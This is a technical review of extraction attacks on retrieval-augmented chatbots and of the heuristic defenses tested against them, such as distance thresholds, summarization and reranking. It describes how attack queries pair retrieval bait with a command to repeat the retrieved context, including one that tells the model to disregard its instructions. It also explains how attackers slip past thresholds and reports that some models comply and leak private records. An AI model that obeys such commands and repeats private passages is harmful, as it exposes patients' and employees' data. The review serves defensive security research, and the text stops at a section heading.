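# Heuristic defenses against knowledge-base extraction in RAG systems, and how attacks defeat them

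## How a RAG knowledge base is extracted and how protection is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer questions from documents that were not in its training data. For each question, the software retrieves a few relevant pieces of text from a document store, called the knowledge base, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG systems in medicine, finance and law, among other fields. The knowledge base is often private, and users see only the answers.

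A RAG knowledge base is less private than it appears, because the model can repeat anything the software retrieves. A user who sends enough well-chosen queries can copy much of the knowledge base piece by piece, which security researchers call an extraction attack. Since 2024, they have published many such attacks, along with a few low-overhead countermeasures that an operator can add to an existing system. These countermeasures have no formal proof of security, so the evidence for each comes from experiments, and the strength of that evidence depends on which attack the experiment used and what it measured.

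### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot's knowledge base holds past conversations between doctors and patients. The operator has already divided these documents into passages (many papers call them chunks) and run each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. This list, called an embedding, works like a position on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A database stores each passage with its embedding.

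When the question comes in, the same embedding model gives it a position too, and a component called the retriever looks for the stored passages nearest to it. Suppose the closest is a conversation about ibuprofen and hypertension at distance 0.52, the next a conversation about painkillers and heart disease at 0.61, and the third a conversation about a sprained ankle at 0.88. If the operator has told the retriever to return two passages, the ankle stays out. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, use the straight-line distance between embeddings for this step. With $q$ for the query, $D$ for the knowledge base, $e$ for an embedding and $k$ for the number of passages to return, the retriever picks

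$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = k}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{d \in S} \lVert e_q - e_d \rVert_2$$

or in words, the $k$ passages nearest to the query. This is top-$k$ retrieval. Other systems use cosine similarity, which runs the other way (a higher value means a closer match).

The software now combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the two passages and the user's question into a single prompt. The model uses this prompt to write an answer, perhaps a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The user sees only the answer. Many commercial systems add components, such as a rewriter that rephrases the query before retrieval or a reranker that reorders the passages afterwards, but the basic sequence of steps is the same.

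Two features of this design help an attacker. Plain top-$k$ retrieval always returns passages, even when none are relevant, so a question about submarines still retrieves the two nearest medical conversations. The model also receives the operator's instructions, the private passages and the user's words as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow.

### What the attacker can do, and what there is to lose

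*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing extraction attacks, describes the usual threat model. The attacker sends queries through the normal interface like any other user, reads the final answers, and tries to collect as many different passages as possible in a limited number of rounds. The attacker does not know which language model or retriever the system uses. The general topic is easier to guess because most public RAG applications provide an introduction and sample information about their contents, as *RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes.

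The limit on queries matters because each query costs money and could alert the operator. On a commercial service that bills by usage, the attacker pays for the stolen text as model output. *SNAPRAG* (2026), which presents a low-cost attack, estimates this output as roughly the number of retrieved passages times their length. A thousand queries that each return four passages of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would therefore produce about 800,000 tokens. Many attacks also need a second language model to write the queries, an expense that the *SNAPRAG* method avoids. Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of 200 queries per attack partly because a longer series might trigger an operator's monitoring. However, an attacker can get around such a limit by spreading the queries over several accounts, as Cohen, Bitton and Nassi observe in *RAG-based GenAI Worm* (2024).

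An operator can lose private data, such as the phone numbers in a company's email or the prescriptions in a medical record, or content that was expensive to make. Zhang and colleagues describe how a good knowledge base takes money and expert labor to build, while copying it through the chat window is comparatively easy. A single leaked medical record can do harm, whereas a publisher of technical manuals loses little from one copied paragraph but a lot if the whole library is copied. *Connect the Dots* (2026) studies this large-scale copying. Its attack, RAGCrawler, planned its queries with a map of the entities it had already found and reached up to 84.4% of a knowledge base within 1,000 queries.

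### The two halves of an attack query

An attacker must use one message to make the retriever fetch text worth stealing and make the model include that text in its answer. Older attacks only had to do the second. Methods for recovering a model's training data involve no retriever, and methods for stealing a system prompt target a fixed text that is always in the model's context.

Zeng and colleagues joined two pieces of text. The *information part* is the bait for the retriever: its meaning determines where on the map the query lands. The *command part* tells the model to repeat whatever the retriever has returned. In a targeted attack, the information part aims at a particular kind of content. To collect phone numbers from emails, for example, Zeng and colleagues used the sort of words that usually come just before a phone number; to collect medical cases, they named a disease. In an untargeted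 attack the attacker wants anything at all, and they used random snippets of web text, which scatter the queries across the map. (Jiang and colleagues use the same two words differently. For them an attack is targeted when the attacker already knows the field the knowledge base covers.)

The command affects which passages are retrieved, because the embedding model encodes the entire message. Zeng and colleagues compared four commands of different lengths. The longest, which also told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, reduced the number of different passages retrieved, probably because it made up so much of each query that the queries were all similar. With no command or a one-word command, retrieval was varied but the model repeated little of the retrieved text. A short, explicit request worked best. An attack can also omit the command and rely on natural questions, as in the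 Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA) of Wang and co-authors.

Zeng's queries are fixed in advance and don't depend on the system's answers. Later attacks are mostly adaptive, which can mean that the attack adjusts to the system's responses or that its author designed it with a particular defense in mind. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), by Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, uses the first sense, classifying Zeng's method as non-adaptive and both its own method and the Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA) as adaptive. DGEA, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, picks a point in embedding space far from everything already extracted, then swaps tokens in the query one at a time until the query lands near that point. The resulting query looks like gibberish to a person. RAG-Thief, renamed CopyBreak in later versions of the paper, has a language model guess what comes before or after the passages it has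 already extracted, then uses those guesses to query for more. Jiang and colleagues report that it recovered more than 70% of the passages in test applications, including ones they had built themselves on OpenAI's and ByteDance's commercial platforms.

### Where a defense can act

A defender can step in at any of five points along the path from question to answer.

| Point in the pipeline | What a defense does there |
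|---|---|
| Query | Rejects a suspicious query, or rewrites it, before retrieval |
| Retrieval | Returns only passages that lie close enough to the query |
| Passages | Replaces the original text with a summary or a rewrite |
| System prompt | Forbids the model to repeat the documents |
| Output | Compares the finished answer with the passages and blocks it if they overlap too much |

These defenses are all heuristic, meaning that each relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like, such as that its queries land far from any real passage, that they contain a recognizable command, or that the stolen text comes out word for word. A defense may work very well when its assumption holds, but an attacker who can make the assumption false can bypass it, and no theorem limits how much then leaks. Differential privacy, the standard alternative, adds calibrated randomness so that the presence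 or absence of any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, whatever the attacker tries. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have applied it to retrieval scores and embeddings. However, the randomness makes answers less accurate.

Official advice to operators starts with who may retrieve what. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, recommends fine-grained access controls and a strict partition of the database between groups of users, so that the retriever never fetches a passage the user has no right to read. Elastic, a search company, offers its document-level security for the same purpose in its *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. The press release *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen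 mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (DSK, 2025) presents 18 pages of legal and technical advice from Germany's data protection authorities for companies and public bodies that use RAG or plan to. Access control is the sounder measure where it fits, but it doesn't help with a public chatbot that has to answer every visitor from the same store. Operators of such chatbots have only the heuristic defenses left.

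### Counting what leaks

Suppose an attacker sends 10 queries and the retriever returns 4 passages for each. That makes 40 retrieved passages, but many are repeats, and only 18 are distinct. The attack's *extraction efficiency* at the retrieval stage is 18 / 40 = 0.45. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, call this measure "retriever extraction effectiveness" and define it in general as

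$$\mathrm{EE}^{R} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{R}^t \cap \mathcal{D}^*\right|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\mathcal{R}^t|}$$

with $\mathcal{R}^t$ the passages retrieved for query number $t$, $T$ the number of queries and $\mathcal{D}^*$ the passages the attacker is after. In an untargeted attack $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the whole knowledge base.

The denominator of efficiency differs between papers. Qi and colleagues divide by the number of passages the retriever returned, while Zhang and colleagues divide by the number it could have returned, $k$ times the number of queries. Without a defense, the two usually agree. Suppose a filter in the example above lets through only 20 passages, 12 of them distinct. The attacker gets a third fewer distinct passages, and efficiency falls from 0.45 to 0.30 under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, it rises to 0.60 because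 the filter has also removed repeats.

Efficiency is also a poor measure of how much of the store an attack has extracted. Eighteen passages make up 90% of a store of 20, but less than 0.004% of a store of 500,000. Coverage is the share of the whole store that an attack extracts, and high coverage tends to come from small stores or long attacks. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi extracted between 80% and 99.8% of a medical database, which Qi and colleagues list as a sample of 1,000 records. In an extended run of the *Pirates of the RAG* attack, Zhang and colleagues measured 47.0% coverage after 1,000 queries and 83.7% after 6,000, with the last 1,000 queries adding 1.5 percentage points.

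To extract a passage, an attacker must get the system to retrieve it and then reproduce it in the answer. Studies usually measure reproduction with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the passage, so a complete copy scores 1. Several studies count a passage as leaked when the score is above 0.5, though some combine recall with a penalty for extra words in the answer. Zhang and colleagues use recall alone for their leakage counts, sensibly reasoning that a record has still leaked even if the answer contains other text.

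Multiplying the share of possible passages that the queries reach by the share of queries that make the model repeat them gives a good estimate of total leakage. If the attacker in the example reaches 0.45 of the possible passages and half the queries succeed, about 0.225 should leak. Zhang and colleagues found that this product closely tracks measured leakage across attacks, models and datasets. When they ran Zeng's attack on Enron emails with Gemini-3-flash, the queries reached 87.4% of the ideal maximum number of distinct passages, and 88.5% of the queries triggered a leak. The product is 77%, close to the measured 72.3%. A defense therefore stops the attack if it reduces either factor to zero, and roughly halves the leak if it halves one factor.

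*Attack success rate*, the share of queries that succeed, is the least consistent of the common measures because each study defines success for itself. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful if a second language model judges the answer informative and the retriever returned at least one passage the attacker wanted, even if the answer copies nothing. Zhang and colleagues require a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5, and they renamed their measure to prevent confusion. A fluent paraphrase of a private record can therefore count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

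#### Wording and facts

That disagreement reflects a difference between two kinds of leak. Suppose a knowledge base contains this invented 20-word record: "I am 34 and have taken sertraline 50 mg since my divorce in March but the panic attacks are back." If a chatbot prints the sentence, that is *verbatim leakage*. It might instead answer: "One patient, aged 34, reported recurring panic attacks despite taking sertraline after a marriage ended in spring." The longest shared sequence is three words, so ROUGE-L recall is 3 / 20, or 0.15, and any filter or metric with a cutoff of 0.5 on this score would pass the answer as harmless. The answer is still *fact leakage*, because it reveals the patient's age, illness, medication and divorce.

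Much of the literature defines extraction as recovering the exact wording of the stored text. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), for example, makes verbatim output part of the attacker's goal. This definition is reasonable for a novel or a textbook, since the wording is a good part of what the owner sells, but it misses most of the harm for medical or personnel records, where a paraphrase can also reveal private information.

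To catch paraphrases, Qi and colleagues add a semantic score that measures how close the embeddings of the answer and the passages are. This helps, but an answer can score fairly high without disclosing private information, as a general remark about panic attacks and antidepressants would when compared with the invented record. Counting leaked facts properly would require listing the facts in each passage and checking each one against the answer.

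A defense can also fail by making answers much worse for legitimate users. The quality of these answers, called *utility*, has no standard measure either. Zeng and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare answers with reference answers on the medical data, and on the emails they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Qi and colleagues tracked how many relevant passages the retriever still found. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade faithfulness, or whether the answer sticks to the passages.

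### The two main test beds

Zeng and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2024 on about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and about 200,000 medical dialogues from the website HealthcareMagic. Each email or dialogue was one passage, and the retriever returned two passages per query. GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 generated the answers. Each attack consisted of 250 queries. They then tested three countermeasures (reranking, summaries and a distance threshold), using only the smaller Llama model.

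Their undefended result is the field's starting baseline. With GPT-3.5 and the Enron emails, 250 untargeted queries, made of random web text and a polite request, retrieved 452 distinct passages out of a possible 500. In 121 cases the model's output closely matched retrieved text, by the ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5. The attacker obtained 208 closely matching passages, or 42% of the possible 500. Targeted queries against the same model extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails and 148 medical dialogues about the chosen diseases. Varying the embedding model and the randomness of the model's output changed these numbers but did not stop the leak.

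Some models newer than GPT-3.5 refuse the untargeted attack, but others comply. Zhang and colleagues repeated it on Enron emails and averaged the results over three versions of a RAG system. The attack extracted 72.3% of the ideal maximum from Gemini-3-flash and 69.5% from GPT-5.1, but only 0.1% from DeepSeek-V3. RAG-Thief, which words its command differently, still extracted 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails. Across the models tested, those that scored higher on a standard test of instruction-following also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), as one would expect, since the command part of the attack is an instruction.

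A defense tested on one model with one attack may therefore do well only because of that pairing. Qi and colleagues built a benchmark to compare attacks and defenses under the same conditions, and presented it at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026. Its four datasets are the Enron emails, HealthCareMagic, a set of questions and answers on the Harry Potter novels, and a Pokémon encyclopedia, so it covers both private data and intellectual property. The main comparison tests four defenses: a similarity threshold on retrieval, a system prompt that forbids disclosure, an instruction to summarize, and a language model that screens incoming queries. Further experiments vary the embedding model, the answering model (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models) and how the knowledge base is divided, and add medical data in Chinese and Vietnamese.

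Three of the six attacks are random baselines. One uses random tokens, another has a language model write random sentences, and the third aims each query at a random point in the embedding space, drawn from ordinary English text. The other three are DGEA, CopyBreak and IKEA. Every attack except IKEA uses the same command, so differences in what those five retrieve come from the bait.

With no defense in place, DGEA had the highest retrieval efficiency, averaging 60.9% over the four datasets. The random-point baseline reached 56.9%, which suggests that DGEA's elaborate search for unexplored regions adds little. CopyBreak reached 26.5% and IKEA 24.5%. This ranking overstates DGEA's practical advantage, because its queries are tuned to one embedding model and a real attacker seldom knows which model the target runs. When Qi and colleagues let the target use a different one, DGEA's efficiency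 dropped sharply, while CopyBreak and IKEA, which write natural sentences, held steady. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, DGEA never reached more than 17.1% of the possible passages, while Zeng's random web snippets reached over 80% on the Enron emails.

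## Distance thresholds on retrieval

A distance threshold stops the retriever from returning passages when none are relevant, as plain top-$k$ retrieval did with the question about submarines. The operator sets a maximum distance $p$, and the retriever returns a passage only if it is one of the $k$ nearest and also lies closer to the query than $p$. With $S^{*}$ for the $k$ nearest passages, the rule is

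$$S_p = \{\, d \in S^{*} : \lVert e_q - e_d \rVert_2 < p \,\}$$

In the ibuprofen example, the two nearest conversations were at distances of 0.52 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the first and drops the second. For the submarine question, the nearest conversation might be at 1.1, so the model receives no passages and has nothing private to repeat.

The check adds almost no computation because the retriever has already calculated the distances. It assumes that extraction queries land farther from the passages than real questions do. Qi and colleagues explain that this is often true because many attacks use queries chosen to reach as much of the knowledge base as possible, with little regard for whether they make sense as questions about its contents. Examples include random web text and the gibberish that DGEA produces.

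### Converting distance to similarity

Some studies give their thresholds as distances and others as cosine similarities. If every embedding has length 1, as is common, one converts directly into the other:

$$d^2 = \lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 - 2\,a \cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$$

A distance of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82.

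This matters for the first published test of a threshold, by Zeng and colleagues. They describe their cutoff as a straight-line distance, but they stored their embeddings in the vector database Chroma, whose default "l2" setting reports the *squared* distance, according to its *Configure Collections* documentation. Squaring doesn't change which passages are nearest, so it doesn't affect top-$k$ retrieval, but it does change which passages fall within a given cutoff. If the experiment kept the default, a threshold of 0.6 is a value of $d^2$ and corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.70.

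The squared reading is probably right, because retrieval still considerably improved the answers to new medical questions at 0.2, the strictest threshold in the experiment. On that reading, a question needed a similarity of at least 0.90 to a stored conversation, whereas the literal reading requires at least 0.98, which would make many of the new questions near-duplicates of stored ones. Both figures assume embeddings of length 1, as in the usage examples for BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5*, the embedding model in the experiment.

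### Medical records and emails under a threshold

Zeng and colleagues ran their targeted and untargeted attacks at a series of thresholds. To measure utility, they held back 1% of each dataset and tested the system on 1,000 of those items. The table shows the leaks at each threshold and the equivalent cosine similarity if the threshold is read as a squared distance.

| Threshold | Cosine similarity | Medical, untargeted | Medical, targeted | Medical answer quality | Email, untargeted | Email, targeted |
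|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 129 | 122 | 0.391 | 157 | 116 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 123 | 118 | 0.363 | 155 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 68 | 127 | 0.361 | 97 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 5 | 112 | 0.370 | 12 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 73 | 0.358 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.274 | 0 | 0 |

The untargeted columns count passages that the output closely matched (ROUGE-L above 0.5). The targeted columns count medical conversations about the chosen diseases, and pieces of personal information from the emails. Answer quality is the ROUGE-L score against the real doctor's reply, and it was 0.100 with no retrieval. Even with no threshold, the medical attacks in this sweep retrieved fewer passages than those in the main experiment, so this sweep's numbers are comparable only with each other.

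On the medical data, a threshold of 0.6 cut the leak from untargeted attacks from 129 passages to 5, while answer quality fell from 0.391 to 0.370. At the same setting, the targeted attack's extractions fell only from 122 to 112, and that fall is probably noise, since the number of extractions rose and fell at the settings between no threshold and 0.6. The retriever returned 236 distinct passages to the attacker both with no threshold and at 0.6, so the threshold seems to have blocked nothing at that setting. At 0.4, 73 extractions remained, and only the 0.2 setting stopped the attack.

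The two attacks differ in how close their queries are to the stored passages. One uses snippets from random web pages, which have little to do with any patient. The other asks for advice about a named disease, and the retriever, as designed, places that request close to every stored conversation about the disease.

The 0.2 setting would probably work less well in practice than in the test, where nothing leaked and the system kept about 60% of the improvement that retrieval brings. The test questions were full messages from patients on the same website, in the same style as the stored conversations, so they were probably unusually close to them. A short question would be farther away and would more often retrieve no passages. The attack queries were a short phrase about a disease followed by a command, and an attacker who wrote more like a patient would probably get closer to the stored conversations.

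The email results are better for the defender. A threshold of 0.4 stopped both attacks, and answer quality, measured by perplexity (lower is better), did not suffer. Perplexity was 1.141 at 0.4, compared with 1.204 with no threshold and 1.378 with no retrieval, according to the appendix tables of Zeng and colleagues. Dropping distant passages may have helped by removing some irrelevant text. But all these scores are close to 1, the lowest possible perplexity, and a low score doesn't show that the system completed an email correctly.

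The targeted email attack probably failed because its bait was too generic. The words that come before a phone number could appear in thousands of emails on any topic, whereas the medical bait named a subject. A targeted attack therefore gets past a threshold only if its queries share a topic with the passages it is meant to extract.

A later survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), greatly overstates how much distance thresholds reduced performance in this experiment. It reports that thresholding lowered ROUGE-L from 0.39 to 0.13, but the original tables show that drop, from 0.391 to 0.128, for a different defense, summarization. The lowest score with a threshold was 0.274.

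### Newer attacks against a threshold

A threshold acts before the language model runs, so the age of Llama 2 matters less here than for defenses that depend on the model's behavior. The 2024 test is limited more by its attacks, which were simple and fixed in advance. The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues addresses this limitation by using DGEA, IKEA and RAG-Thief (under its later name, CopyBreak).

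On the medical data, the passages retrieved by DGEA and the random-point baseline had similarity scores clustered around 0.2. Scores clustered around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak, which write natural sentences related to the contents of the knowledge base.

Qi and colleagues raised the cutoff from −1, which filters nothing, to 0.7. Cutoffs up to 0 changed nothing because almost every score was above 0. At 0.3, retrieval efficiency dropped sharply for DGEA and the three random baselines, but less for IKEA and CopyBreak. At 0.5 and 0.7, it was close to zero for nearly every attack. However, the retriever's recall, the share of relevant passages it finds, also fell steeply between 0.3 and 0.7. A moderate cutoff therefore filters out most gibberish, but a cutoff strict enough to stop the natural-language attacks also withholds relevant passages from legitimate users.

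The main comparison gives retrieval efficiency as a percentage, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows results for a modified version of each attack with more varied queries.

| Attack | No defense | Threshold | Threshold, with more varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Random points | 56.9 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
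| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 36.5 |

With the defense in place, DGEA lost more than half its efficiency and CopyBreak lost about a sixth, but IKEA's efficiency rose from 24.5% to 31.3%.

#### Did the threshold help IKEA?

Much of the rise in efficiency may come from the benchmark's denominator, which counts only the passages returned and so shrinks under a threshold. Suppose the retriever returns 1,000 passages to IKEA with no threshold. An efficiency of 24.5% means that 245 of them are distinct. If a threshold removes 400 passages, an efficiency of 31.3% means that 188 of the remaining 600 are distinct. The attacker then gets almost a quarter fewer distinct passages, even though the efficiency is higher.

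The break-even point is 24.5 / 31.3, or about 0.78. If the threshold removed more than roughly 22% of what IKEA would have retrieved, IKEA reached fewer distinct passages than before. With a fixed list of queries, a threshold could only remove passages. But IKEA moves away from topics that yield nothing, so a threshold could in principle steer it toward more productive ones. The published averages don't show which effect was larger. Dividing by the number of passages the retriever *could* have returned, as Zhang and colleagues do, would remove the ambiguity.

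The same arithmetic makes the threshold look less effective against DGEA than it was. With no defense, DGEA would reach 609 distinct passages in 1,000. If the threshold removed 400, an efficiency of 24.0% would leave 144 distinct passages, a loss of about 76% instead of the 61% calculated from the two efficiency figures. The true loss may be larger, because DGEA's low similarity scores mean the threshold probably removed more than 400.

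IKEA's efficiency did not rise in other languages. With a multilingual embedding model, it fell from 15.8% to 13.7% on Chinese medical dialogues and from 24.2% to 22.2% on Vietnamese medical questions. DGEA's efficiency again fell much more, from 51.0% to 29.0% on the Chinese data and from 39.5% to 19.5% on the Vietnamese data. Together, the results suggest that a threshold does little to reduce IKEA's efficiency.

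A distance threshold reduces how many passages an attacker reaches, but it doesn't stop the model from copying the passages that are still retrieved. In the multilingual tests, the word overlap between DGEA's output and the retrieved passages in Vietnamese was 99% without the threshold and 100% with it.

### Why on-topic queries get through

Suppose a visitor who takes ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets asks the medical chatbot whether they are safe together, and an attacker asks the same question to see what the system reveals. The two queries have the same embedding and the same distance to every passage. No distance threshold can block one and allow the other, because distance measures what a query is about, not why someone sent it.

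The same is true of whole sets of queries. If an attacker's queries have the same spread of distances as those of ordinary users, a cutoff that admits 95% of users' queries also admits about 95% of the attacker's. Tightening the cutoff to admit 80% rejects one in five legitimate queries and about the same proportion of the attacker's, but the attacker can make up the loss by sending a few more. The defense works only to the extent that attack queries are less relevant than users' queries, and an attacker can make them relevant.

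An attacker usually needs little inside knowledge to write queries that pass the distance threshold, since a public chatbot's introduction tends to reveal its subject. IKEA builds ordinary questions around topics in that field. RAG-Thief bases its next queries on text it has already extracted, so they resemble passages known to be in the knowledge base.

The *ALDEN* (2026) attack instead estimates which topics the knowledge base contains and concentrates its queries there. In a targeted attack on the medical data with no threshold, it used 250 queries to extract 349 pieces of personal information from a system running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method of Zeng and colleagues extracted 88 in the same test. As expected, *ALDEN* extracted less as the similarity threshold was raised in steps from 0.1 to 0.9. A strict enough filter will stop any attack, but it is harder to keep the system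 useful at that setting.

A threshold also applies to each query separately, so two hundred reasonable questions all pass even if together they cover most of the knowledge base. RAGFort, a purpose-built research defense, instead limits retrieval across topics.

#### Making the queries differ from one another

An attacker can also extract more text with the queries that do pass. Existing attacks mostly steer each new query away from the passages they have already extracted, but Qi and colleagues noticed that the queries can still resemble each other. In an extreme case, every query could be far from the extracted text but almost identical to the previous query, so the retriever would keep returning the same few passages.

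They modified all six attacks to avoid this. DGEA and the random-point baseline, which optimize their queries numerically, now include a term that rewards distance from earlier queries. The other four discard a new query if it is too similar to a previous one.

Every attack improved, with or without a threshold. With a threshold, DGEA rose from 24.0% to 30.4%, the random-point baseline from 28.7% to 36.8%, and IKEA from 31.3% to 36.5%. CopyBreak gained only one percentage point. This simple change recovers some of the loss caused by the threshold, although DGEA remains far below its undefended 60.9%. The threshold no longer visibly affects IKEA, whose modified version scores 35.5% with no defense and 36.5% with a threshold (with the same caution about the shrinking denominator).

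### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff that works well in one system can be useless in another. In the benchmark, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 blocked nearly every attack. In the 2024 experiment, a threshold equivalent to 0.70 did not weaken the targeted medical attack. If the database reported ordinary rather than squared distances, that threshold would be equivalent to 0.82, but the two results would differ just as much.

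Part of the explanation is that embedding models use the similarity scale differently. BAAI warns that scores from its BGE models fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that two sentences are similar. Version 1.5, which the 2024 experiment used, reduces the problem. BAAI advises users to check the scores on their own data before choosing a cutoff, which may be 0.8, 0.85 or even 0.9.

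Other studies found similar differences. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) tested thresholds against another kind of attack on retrieval systems. The embedding model e5-large-v2 kept its full retrieval quality at a cutoff of 0.75, while gtr-t5-base had already lost a little by 0.60. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested a cutoff on systems that store knowledge as a network of entities and relationships. The cutoff reduced both extraction and answer quality, and at 0.8 most queries retrieved almost nothing.

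A threshold's effect can also depend on the language of the data or the embedding model that goes with it. In the English benchmark, the threshold cut the efficiency of random tokens from 20.3% to 11.2%. On the Chinese data, efficiency only fell from 15.0% to 14.8%, and on the Vietnamese data it stayed at 7.5%. Random tokens are the crudest attack in the benchmark and should be the easiest for a threshold to catch. An operator who switches embedding models therefore has to set the threshold again, and should test it with attack queries as well as real ones.

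For a public chatbot, the most defensible distance threshold is one that nearly all real questions pass, so that few users are affected. It should still stop much of the lowest-effort extraction, such as attacks that use random web text as queries. An attacker then has to ask about the subject of the knowledge base.

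## Summarizing or rewriting passages before the model answers

A summarizer changes the text of retrieved passages, whereas a distance threshold limits which passages reach the model. After retrieval, the software sends each passage and the user's query to a second language model, which keeps only the parts relevant to the query. If nothing is relevant, it returns nothing. The answering model receives only this condensed text.

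Suppose the medical knowledge base contains an invented record in which a patient writes, "I'm Dana, 41, a school bus driver in Leeds. I started lithium for bipolar disorder in May. I take ibuprofen for my knee, and now my hands shake." The doctor replies that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and that Dana should stop taking it and have a blood test. Another user asks whether ibuprofen can cause shaking in people on lithium. An *extractive* summary copies the relevant sentences, here the one about the shaking hands and the doctor's reply. An *abstractive* summary rephrases them, perhaps as "a patient on lithium developed a tremor after taking ibuprofen". Both summaries omit Dana's name, job and city. If the query is unrelated web text, such as a passage about garden furniture, the summary should be empty.

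The defense therefore assumes that the details worth stealing are irrelevant to the query that retrieved them.

### The 2024 test

Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of summary using the smaller Llama 2 model to write the answers. The table shows leaks from 250 queries per attack. As in their threshold test, the untargeted rows count closely matching passages, and answer quality is the ROUGE-L score against the real doctor's reply.

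| | No summary | Extractive | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, untargeted | 113 | 52 | 44 |
| Email, untargeted | 182 | 127 | 98 |
| Medical, targeted (conversations) | 89 | 42 | 41 |
| Email, targeted (pieces of personal data) | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Medical answer quality | 0.391 | 0.128 | 0.129 |

Abstractive summaries cut the untargeted leak by 61% on the medical data and 46% on the emails. These reductions are surprisingly small, because most of the summaries should have been empty when the query was random web text. The likely reason is that the summarizer received the attacker's whole query, including the command to repeat the context, and every sentence of a passage is relevant to that command.

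The prompts for the two kinds of summary were also nearly the same. Both included an instruction to extract the relevant parts "AS IS", and the abstractive one only left out a closing reminder not to edit them. A clear instruction to rephrase would probably have reduced verbatim leakage further.

Part of the measured reduction could come from the 0.5 cutoff. An extract that copies 30% of a record exactly has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.30 and an F1 score of 0.46 (2 × 0.3 / 1.3). Both are below the cutoff, so the extract doesn't count as a leak, even if it contains the patient's name and diagnosis. But the summaries did stop a good deal of copying. Zeng and colleagues also counted the passages from which the output copied at least 20 tokens, and on the medical data this number fell from 117 to 64 and 51.

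#### Targeted attacks

In the main text of their preprint, Zeng and colleagues say that summaries had a limited effect on targeted attacks, and that the amount of personal information leaked from the Enron emails increased. Their appendix supports neither statement. On the medical data, summaries cut the targeted leak by more than half, about as much as the untargeted one. On the emails, the targeted leak went from 12 to 11 with extractive summaries and stayed at 12 with abstractive ones.

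The statement about the emails may describe a different run. The main experiment retrieved 322 distinct emails and extracted 107 pieces of personal information from the same model, while the appendix run retrieved only 134 emails. Judging by the published numbers, summaries made no difference to the targeted email attack.

The email results hint at why. With extractive summaries, the number of emails that the model copied from fell from 32 to 21, while the number of personal details barely changed. The summarizer may have cut the text around a phone number but kept the number itself, since the bait was a phrase such as "my phone number is". This evidence is weak because there were only a dozen details in total.

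The medical result probably makes the defense look better than it is, because a conversation counted as extracted only if the output repeated a stretch of it word for word.

#### The cost in answer quality

With extractive summaries, the medical answers scored 0.128, close to the 0.100 of a system without retrieval, so the system lost about 90% of the gain from retrieval. A distance threshold of 0.4 kept almost 90% of that gain and stopped the untargeted attack completely. In this experiment, summaries were worse than a threshold for both answer quality and protection against extraction, at least when the attack used random web text.

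ROUGE-L may exaggerate the damage. The real replies come from the same website as the stored ones, so a model that imitates a stored reply gains points for phrases with little medical content, which a summarizer removes. The summarizer may also have returned nothing for many genuine questions, because another patient's conversation doesn't strictly answer a new patient's question. Zeng and colleagues published no comparable figures for the emails.

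### Re-ranking

A reranker scores each retrieved passage against the query and puts the highest-scoring ones closest to the question. This was meant to make the answering model focus on relevant text and repeat less of the rest.

Re-ranking made little difference. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, it changed the untargeted leak from 114 to 115 passages on the medical data and from 112 to 93 on the emails. The targeted leak rose from 89 to 98 conversations on the medical data and fell from 100 to 86 personal details on the emails. *ALDEN* (2026) tested a method that also favors passages unlike those it has already chosen, and found almost no effect.

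This is unsurprising, because reordering passages doesn't remove any of them. With two passages per query, a reranker can only swap them. It would protect the knowledge base only if the system then discarded low-scoring passages, which would make it another relevance threshold.

### An instruction instead of a second model

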